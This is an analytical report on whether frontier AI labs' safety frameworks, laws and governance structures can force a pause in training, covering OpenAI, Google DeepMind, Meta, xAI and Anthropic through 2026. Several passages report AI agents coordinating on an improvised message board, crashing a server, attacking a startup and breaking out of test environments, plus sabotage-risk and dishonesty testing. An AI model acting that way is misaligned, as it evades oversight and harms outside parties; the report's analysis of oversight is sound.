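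The finding about the chief executive is the most relevant to pauses, and the framework's text supports it. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept remaining risk. The board may reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require it to. The complaint about narrow coverage matters less here because OpenAI wrote the framework for a few catastrophic risks and deals with others elsewhere. A lab could also have a firm stopping rule for three dangers even if it had none for thirty others.

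Requiring a guarantee is also a severe test. Almost any policy a company writes for itself would fail, because the company can disregard or rewrite it. Coggins and colleagues studied wording, so their analysis doesn't show how often OpenAI follows its framework when doing so is expensive, or whether staff treat "must" as binding although nobody outside can enforce it. Anthropic's old policy shows that such wording can have practical effects. The analysis does establish that a reader can't infer a future pause from the words "halt further development" alone.

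### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, according to its *Frontier safety* page. Under the first, if a model approached a danger threshold before the mitigations were ready, Google would put deployment or development on hold, or take further steps to keep the model from crossing the threshold without them.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, lists the conditions under which the company will consider a model's risk acceptable "for further development or deployment". These conditions apply once a model reaches a critical capability level or one of the lower "tracked" levels introduced in that version. For most of these levels, Google must judge that safeguards on the model's use have reduced the risk enough and that the security protecting its weights is adequate.

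Google's condition about safeguards on use doesn't apply to further development. For dangers from misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, Google requires those safeguards "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For models that can automate AI research or might act against their developers' wishes, it also requires them for high-risk internal deployment.

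Google can satisfy the remaining condition, security, in several ways. It can reach the recommended security level, or decide that its existing level is adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. Google could therefore continue with poor protection for its weights if every other lab's protection were equally poor. For an open model, whose weights anyone can download, it can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

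If a Google model became able to carry out serious cyberattacks halfway through training, and the company had no working protection against misuse, Google would have to hold back the public release. It could still finish training the model and let its own staff use it, provided that it judged the weights secure enough. OpenAI would have to halt development of a model it rated Critical, but the two companies' thresholds don't match exactly. Google defines its critical levels by the minimum capability needed to cause severe harm, which sounds closer to OpenAI's High level, where OpenAI can also continue training.

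Google's test already includes a comparison with rivals, so it has no separate exception clause. When Google assesses misuse, it may take into account that similarly capable public models have few protections, which would make the added risk from its own release small. It need not announce that it has relied on this comparison, and the test doesn't require it to stay more careful than its rivals. In the same document, Google says that some mitigations would protect society effectively only if all the relevant organisations adopted them. This is reasonable, but it gives Google little reason to act alone.

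*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged the update an improvement overall, mainly because of its new tracked levels and stronger security standard. It also called the new governance section thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This was the first version Google released without a press release.

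### Meta and xAI

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 has a surprisingly strict rule for a company then known for giving its models away. Meta would stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had identified and Meta could not mitigate the risk. If a model would significantly help with such a scenario but not be enough to enable it, Meta would withhold release until it had reduced the risk.

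The word "uniquely" matters because once a rival has released an equally capable model, it is hard to argue that Meta's model uniquely enables anything. Meta has no explicit exception for competition, but it may not need one, since a careless rival could remove the trigger by releasing such a model. The rule also takes the intended deployment into account, so Meta could respond to a dangerous model by planning a more restricted release.

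xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a fuller Risk Management Framework that August. The August version set numerical conditions for release, which few labs have done. xAI aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Outsiders can at least check a number. But a model that lies in 49% of such tests would pass, and neither figure affects whether training may continue. xAI also said that it would temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. That would be an emergency response to a system already in operation, not a rule against building a more capable one.

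The entries for Meta and xAI below show what the two companies had promised in 2025, and either may have revised its rules since.

| Company, version and date | Trigger | Does it reach development? | Allowance for rivals | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025 | High or Critical capability in one of three areas | Yes at Critical; at High, only through security controls | Explicit, with public acknowledgement and a duty to stay more protective | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse |
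| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | A tracked or critical capability level | Only through the security condition | Part of the ordinary risk test | Google, after periodic reviews |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario and mitigation fails | Yes | None explicit, but a rival's model can remove the trigger | Meta |
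| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Model misses numerical targets for release; imminent catastrophe for a shutdown | No | No development rule to relax | xAI |

### What outside law adds

Lawmakers can require a lab to publish a framework and follow it, or to stop when a danger exceeds some limit. Most current laws are of the first kind, so they require a company to halt at a given threshold only if it has promised to.

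California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company may change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. California can therefore penalize a lab for breaking its own stopping rule, but the law doesn't require a lab to have one or prevent it from deleting one. Because the framework is enforceable, the law also gives companies a reason to leave firm commitments out of it.

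OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework*, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework for the European Union. When OpenAI published it, the company said the Preparedness Framework remains the "foundation" of its approach. The Preparedness Framework contains the order to halt and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

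The two documents describe the top level of cyber capability in almost identical words: a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Only the Preparedness Framework says to halt development at that level. In the Governance Framework, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose risk is unacceptable, and says that it may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the risk is acceptable. That implies some check on development, but OpenAI applies the document to models it has deployed externally and only in some cases to internal ones. On their face, then, OpenAI's clearest promise to stop is in the Preparedness Framework, which has less legal force, though California might argue that the two should be read together because the Governance Framework refers to the Preparedness Framework.

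The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a duty to stop. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must first take measures to make them so, which can include withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

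These rules are weak because each company defines what is acceptable. Under Google's conditions, a model is acceptable for further development without any safeguards against misuse, provided its weights are secure enough. A regulator could challenge a definition as unreasonable, and the European Commission can ask a company to restrict a model in the European market or withdraw it, and fine the company for refusing. These powers threaten a company's sales in Europe more directly than they threaten a training run in the United States.

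New York nearly adopted its own stopping duty. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban didn't cover training, but it applied regardless of what a company had promised. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Proposals for a federal power to block training would go much further.

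## What labs did when a danger threshold was reached

A stopping rule takes effect only when the company declares that its trigger has been met. Anthropic and OpenAI made several such declarations from May 2025 to the summer of 2026. They added safeguards each time and sometimes limited who could use the model, but neither announced that it had stopped training in response.

### Before there were thresholds

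On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on every lab to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, to include all the key companies, and to be imposed by governments if the labs wouldn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

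No lab adopted the pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so OpenAI may have spent part of 2023 doing roughly what the letter asked, though for its own reasons. The letter used a particular model as its limit, and nobody had shown that danger began just above it. A lab that complied would have had no measurement for deciding when to resume.

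OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and held it back for about seven months, until March 2023. It said it spent six of those months making the model safer, with help from more than 50 outside experts who looked for dangerous behaviour. This was a release hold, and a long one by later standards. But OpenAI published no condition for ending it and was preparing a product during the same months. By February 2023, Microsoft was already running GPT-4 in its Bing search engine.

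### How a lab decides

Labs usually begin with automated tests, such as biology questions or hacking exercises. A model that does badly is probably safe. A good score is harder to interpret, because someone who can answer questions about viruses may still be unable to grow one.

In 2025 Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with help from a model. Plans made with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those made without a model. After the trial, Anthropic could no longer dismiss the possibility that a novice could build the weapon, though the trial didn't show this, because a written plan leaves out the laboratory work.

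To judge whether a model has crossed an AI research threshold, labs also survey their own staff. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees before deciding that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold. Such answers are hard to trust. By October 2026, Anthropic staff were estimating in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

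Controlled experiments are failing too, though they should do better. METR (2026) reported in February that its trial with software developers was systematically missing the tasks on which the developers expected AI to help most, so its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low.

None of these methods gives a conclusive answer, and labs have often said they "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold, and treated the threshold as met. This rightly requires evidence that the model is below the threshold, but it relies heavily on the judgement of the people who decide how much doubt is too much. One commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong discussion of the October 2024 version, complained that the trigger had come to depend on leaders' personal judgement rather than on tests set in advance. The same commenter noted that the first version had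 already let Anthropic decide afterwards that a test had been too conservative.

### Five cases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the model the same day. Anthropic had been able to rule out that earlier models were past the weapons threshold. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model was past it. It added classifiers that block dangerous biological and chemical requests in real time, and more than 100 security controls to make model weights harder to steal, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

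OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology as a precaution. The company added two layers of automated monitoring and the power to ban accounts, and immediately began releasing the product to paying customers. It had warned a month earlier that models at this level were coming, so the safeguards were ready when it applied the rating.

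In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software, became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again lacked definitive proof, this time that the model could automate a whole cyberattack. Paying ChatGPT users got the model immediately, but OpenAI at first withheld access through its programming interface and set up a vetting scheme for security professionals.

This time a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its framework requires at this level against a model's own misbehaviour, and had therefore broken California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and that this one had not shown it could. The framework's wording was ambiguous, so OpenAI could choose the reading that let it proceed.

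Anthropic withheld much more in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to some fifty organisations for defensive work and did not offer it to the public. It said the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. No threshold required this restriction, and Anthropic said the decision did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Cyberattacks aren't among the policy's core dangers, which Zvi called odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The public had to wait until June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

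The fifth case also concerns weapons. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy sets one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with new and worse ones. In 2026 Anthropic treated its strongest models as having reached CB-1 but did not declare CB-2 met. It kept ASL-3-type protections in place and kept selling the models. In August it disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the classifiers it relied on as a safeguard, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk, though not above "low".

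### Did the frameworks work?

On one reading, the rules for these first thresholds worked as their designers intended. They required safeguards, and a lab with safeguards ready has no reason to stop. Both companies also acted before they had proof, though they could have used the lack of it as a reason to wait. Even thezvi, who thinks Anthropic broke important promises in 2026, counted the ASL-3 safeguards as a success.

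The other reading is that the labs always found a way to proceed. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it had to meet it. It also handled doubt differently when the consequences were more burdensome. In May 2025 it could not rule out that the weapons threshold had been crossed, and treated it as crossed. In February 2026 it said the AI research threshold was becoming hard to rule out, but judged it not crossed. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which is close to what its policy would have called for if the threshold had been crossed. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the danger from automated research was very low.

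The five cases don't show which of these readings is right. That would take a case in which a lab declared a threshold met, found that its safeguards weren't ready, and waited. Mythos Preview is the closest case, because Anthropic didn't sell it to the general public while it worked on safeguards. But no rule required Anthropic to hold back, so the case is better evidence about the company's judgement than about its framework.

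Holding a model back from customers also did little to slow the next one. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than its best Mythos model. It had no plans to release it, but it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By October the company had finished training Models 3 and 4 as well, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

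### AI that speeds up AI research

The hardest threshold to judge is the one for AI that accelerates its own development. It concerns the pace of a whole company's research, which no test of a single model can measure. Experts also disagree about what the early signs mean. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where some experts saw the use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

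Anthropic has changed this threshold as its models approached it. Under the October 2024 version, quoted in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the threshold was crossed if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, or if a year brought as much progress as two average years between 2018 and early 2024. By July 2026 the first condition was far harder to meet, because it required models that could replace the entire research staff. The second still required a doubling, but Anthropic now compared the pace with the fastest it had sustained without much help from AI. That is also harder to meet if progress between 2018 and early 2024 was ever faster than average. The newer wording is clearer, and Anthropic had good reason to specify that it meant a doubling of progress in capabilities, since readers had taken earlier wording to mean a doubling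 of researchers' productivity.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident than before. Anthropic's best task-based tests were no longer informative because the models scored near the top. In September, with Claude Opus 5.5, it again found no sustained twofold acceleration driven by AI. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in that model's system card, the safety document published with a release.

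#### METR's estimate

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The company provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and research efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

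The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty, and said that AI mostly helped human researchers rather than working alone.

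The estimate could be too high. Progress may be slower on the messy work that fills most jobs than on well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, also noted METR's caveat that the earlier rate may have been understated, which would make the recent one look faster. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic used its right to redact and removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check but argued that the details would help others go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's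 judgement about a company that chose what METR could publish.

#### Whether METR and Anthropic measured the same thing

The system card and METR's estimate both compared the speed of progress in capabilities with an earlier speed, but they differed in date, data and baseline. A system card concerns a model about to be released, whereas METR included unreleased models. METR gave the unreleased models as the reason its figure was higher than the 1.7 times that Anthropic had reported with another model, Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's baseline was Anthropic's own recent pace, while the policy's is the fastest sustained pace without much AI help.

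Another difficulty is how to treat AI's share of the rise. The policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend would plausibly bring still greater acceleration. Anthropic could instead count only AI's share and say that AI had not doubled its progress, even though progress had nearly doubled. For example, if AI explains 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have produced a pace of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

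So the September finding and METR's estimate are compatible, but only narrowly. The margin was already small in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. By METR's calculation, figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by that date. METR also concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported.

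Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read its report beside the policy and thought the threshold had been crossed. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she also worked out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms:

> E = C × M

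Here E is effective compute, C is training compute and M is the algorithmic gain. If E grows twice as fast while C grows at its old rate, M's growth rate must more than double to make up the difference. Cotra estimated that M would have to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widened the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute is unchanged, labour must rise by the square of that increase, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raised this to roughly 10 times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

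That is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but both numbers are uncertain. Cotra's depends on a very simple model, and METR gave the staff polls little weight. Her calculation is more useful as a warning about the threshold, because AI may already have multiplied the research staff's effective labour several times by the time overall progress doubles. A lab that waited for the doubling would then be acting late.

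#### Anthropic declares the threshold met

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its upcoming public share sale to tell investors that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article whose byline also lists a bot. The article quotes the filing directly. Cotra had independently reported the prospectus's wording from the previous week, that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

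The declaration rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy permits this, because an expected doubling also counts. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. That statement doesn't necessarily contradict the declaration. Using forecasts is sensible when benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them, and it lets a lab act before it has proof. But Anthropic has not said which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, so outsiders can't test the forecast.

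The declaration also does not by itself require a stop. According to Zinner, Anthropic's plan under the policy at this point is to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats from "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. Its next Risk Report would probably need outside review, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

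Anthropic must delay only under the two clauses about rivals, and both depend on what it can find out about them. METR examined only Anthropic. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that it hopes to have by March 2028, but outsiders can't tell from this whether OpenAI's own research has doubled in pace. Without clear evidence about its rivals, Anthropic can declare its most serious threshold met and keep training. When it postponed a pretraining run at the end of November, Amodei said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

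## Who inside a company could order a pause

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive is best placed to order a pause. Other people can raise an alarm, hold up a release or replace directors, but it is hard to find anyone else who clearly has the right to stop a training run. A lot therefore depends on what the chief executive hears, and on what others could do if he decided to continue.

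### How a warning travels at OpenAI

The engineers and researchers who run the models will probably be the first people at OpenAI to see a problem. Since August 2026, the 30-minute rule for unexplained alerts has given them some power to act on it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also reports the rule. Larger questions go to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the chief executive.

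The weeks before the Hugging Face attack show how early the process for ordering a pause can fail. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reconstructed these events largely from the company's own disclosures. In May, an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but didn't understand why this mattered. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, days before the attack.

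This went wrong without anyone overruling a safety body. The people who saw the signs thought them too minor to justify stopping, and the public doesn't know whether the board heard about them. The 30-minute rule is a sensible response because staff must now stop if they can't explain a serious alert, whereas before someone had to make the case for stopping. But the rule depends on working monitors, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors reading its models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

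In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This may bring the monitoring closer to the training runs, but it may also leave fewer people whose main job is to warn the chief executive about such risks.

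OpenAI's management can pause work when it wants to, but a pause is harder when management wants to continue. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said in August that staff could not proceed with their workloads until they met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

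### Whether OpenAI's board committee can stop training

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose alongside its duties to shareholders. The nonprofit that had controlled the old company was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI.

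The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI foundation's board can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee can do this even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

It is less clear whether the committee could halt training. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) charges the committee with overseeing safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". It also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions in that area. A training run with weak containment is a safety matter on any ordinary reading, particularly after July, so the committee could plausibly refuse to approve the arrangements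 for one. But halting a release is the strongest measure either agreement names, and "up to and including" usually marks an upper limit. The contract might settle the question. OpenAI had to give it to California's attorney general but had not published it as of early September 2026.

The committee has used its power over releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused others by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain reported the testimony and found it encouraging, though nobody has published which models were involved or how long the delays lasted. A committee that can delay a product by asking for more data has real influence, but the lack of pushback may mean that it only asked for things management could easily accept.

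The committee's independence is limited. In early September Kolter was the only foundation director not also on the corporation's board. The agreements required a second such director within a year of the restructuring, and OpenAI had not yet named one. Kolter may attend the corporation's board meetings and receives the information its directors get, but this helps little if management hasn't told them about a problem. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own oversight staff.

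The duty that applies to all the directors is a stronger protection. On safety and security issues, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. Taken at face value, this bars a director from opposing a safety pause because it would cost money. But OpenAI has not explained how it decides what counts as a safety issue. If management presents the timing of a training run as a question of research planning, financial interests can again influence the decision.

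These powers are harder to remove than a promise in a safety framework, because the foundation must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority and neither side can end the agreement alone. The two sides could still renegotiate it. One commentator told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes if its structure made a stock market listing difficult.

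### What happened when a board used its full authority

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The board had the legal right to do so, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff all pressed for his return. Five days after his dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

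The dispute shows that dismissing the chief executive is a weak way to enforce a pause. The directors could remove him, but they couldn't run the company against the wishes of its largest investor and most of its staff. Many of those staff held valuable shares, and the crisis threatened a company worth more than $80 billion. A board that tried to force a long pause on an unwilling chief executive would probably face the same opponents, with more money at stake. However, the dispute wasn't about a proposed pause, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would have ignored an order to stop training.

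A narrower order, such as delaying one release, might be more likely to succeed because it leaves the chief executive in place and gives staff much less reason to revolt. That may be why Kolter's committee met no resistance. The current committee can act without dismissing anyone, which is an improvement on what the 2023 board did, even if the committee's authority over training is uncertain.

Anthropic's investors and customers asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not. His answer was good news for investors, but it also gave less reason to expect that Anthropic's board would stop the company against its leaders' wishes.

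### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. The responsible scaling officer is the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, a post that the co-founder Jared Kaplan took over in October 2024. The current policy keeps both roles. A determined officer could make it awkward for Amodei to continue development, but does not have an independent veto.

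Above them are the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*; it acts by electing and removing directors. When Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, it divided the votes as follows.

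| Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, subject to a consent rule for one seat |
| The seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters |
| Holders of ordinary shares, including the public | The other 49.9% |
| Employees other than the founders, through a special class | Limited matters only |
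| Strategic partners, through another class | Generally none |

Because of the consent rule, the trust has less power than the phrase "a majority of directors" suggests. The board is to have seven seats. The trust elects three directors, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust also nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but that appointing or removing this director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are likely to control that committee.

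Suppose the trustees conclude that a training run is too dangerous, but Amodei, backed by the other founders, wants to go ahead. The trust can replace its three directors with people who favour a pause, but it still needs a fourth vote. The seventh director could provide that vote, but if that director sides with Amodei, the trust can't replace them without the committee's consent. The arrangement therefore gives the trust influence but doesn't guarantee that it would win.

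Suppose Amodei wants to pause and the public shareholders object. A majority of the founders decides how to cast their special share, so four of the seven could outvote all the other shareholders combined. The shareholders couldn't vote in a new board to restart the training run, but they could sell, and a falling share price would hurt employees who own stock.

The listing therefore left Anthropic's founders securely able to order a pause, but it gave nobody else a reliable way to make them order one. According to Fortune in June, a supermajority of investors had a "kill switch" over part of the company's structure before the listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust after the listing. He also thought the trust still looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trust's 2026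 appointment of Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, fits that description. Bernanke knows a great deal about institutions under stress, but he would have to rely on others to tell him whether a model was dangerous.

Anthropic's founders have promised 80% of their wealth to charity, which should make money a weaker reason for them to continue development. But they may still want to earn more so that they can give more away. The promise also doesn't affect any belief that Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to do good.

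#### What the prospectus tells investors

In its prospectus for the share sale, Anthropic warned that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anthropic also told investors that pursuing its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. An investor who bought shares after reading these warnings would have a weaker complaint if Anthropic later gave up revenue for safety.

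But these passages allow Anthropic to put safety first without requiring it to. Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public purpose, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. OpenAI's directors are barred from considering shareholders' finances when they decide a safety question. OpenAI's written rule is therefore stricter, although Anthropic has the reputation for caution. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that the real test of Anthropic's structure would come when public benefit became costly.

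The rest of the prospectus gives mixed signals. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* noted that Anthropic told investors it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety, without saying how much went to safety. In thezvi's reading, the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and said it would pace development only together with the rest of the industry. A company selling shares has good reason to sound like a normal business, so the prospectus may understate what Amodei would do, but it is still what Anthropic chose to tell investors.

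### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. DeepMind's leaders can recommend a pause and probably order a short one, but Alphabet's management could overrule them or impose a pause against their wishes. A long pause would also affect Google's search and cloud businesses, so DeepMind would be unlikely to make that decision alone.

At Meta the decision rests with Mark Zuckerberg, who is both chief executive and controlling shareholder. As an example of how this affects outside pressure, The Straits Times cited activist shareholders who tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings. The company resisted them, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue.

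Elon Musk is in a similar position at xAI. SpaceX owns the company, and SpaceX's listing in June 2026 concentrated power in his hands. He could stop a training run faster than any committee could, but staff who thought a run was dangerous would have to persuade him. His opinion of the danger doesn't reliably predict whether they would succeed, since he supported the 2023 pause letter and still built xAI.

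### Pressure from staff

A lab can't train a model without its researchers, so staff have power that isn't written into any company charter. In 2026 they began to use it openly. The employee letter *Pacing the Frontier* had over 1,100 signatories when it launched in July. In September several people resigned, and Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, publicly accused the major labs of racing recklessly towards superintelligence.

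That same week, Altman told an all-staff meeting that OpenAI might be able to coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other labs, though he warned that rivals might refuse. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, presented this as a shift that followed the resignations and warnings. The timing makes it plausible that they had some influence. But Altman's statement also followed the disclosures about agents breaking out of their test environments, and OpenAI had given security reasons for the work it had already paused. He also raised the possibility of a joint slowdown, not a unilateral one.

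On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's listing, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in a report on concerns inside both companies about unreleased models. Some employees thought the companies could still fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* added that multiple employees feared their executives would choose profit over safety and no longer understood how severe the risks were. The sources were anonymous, and Anthropic alone had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, so the report can't show how common these views are.

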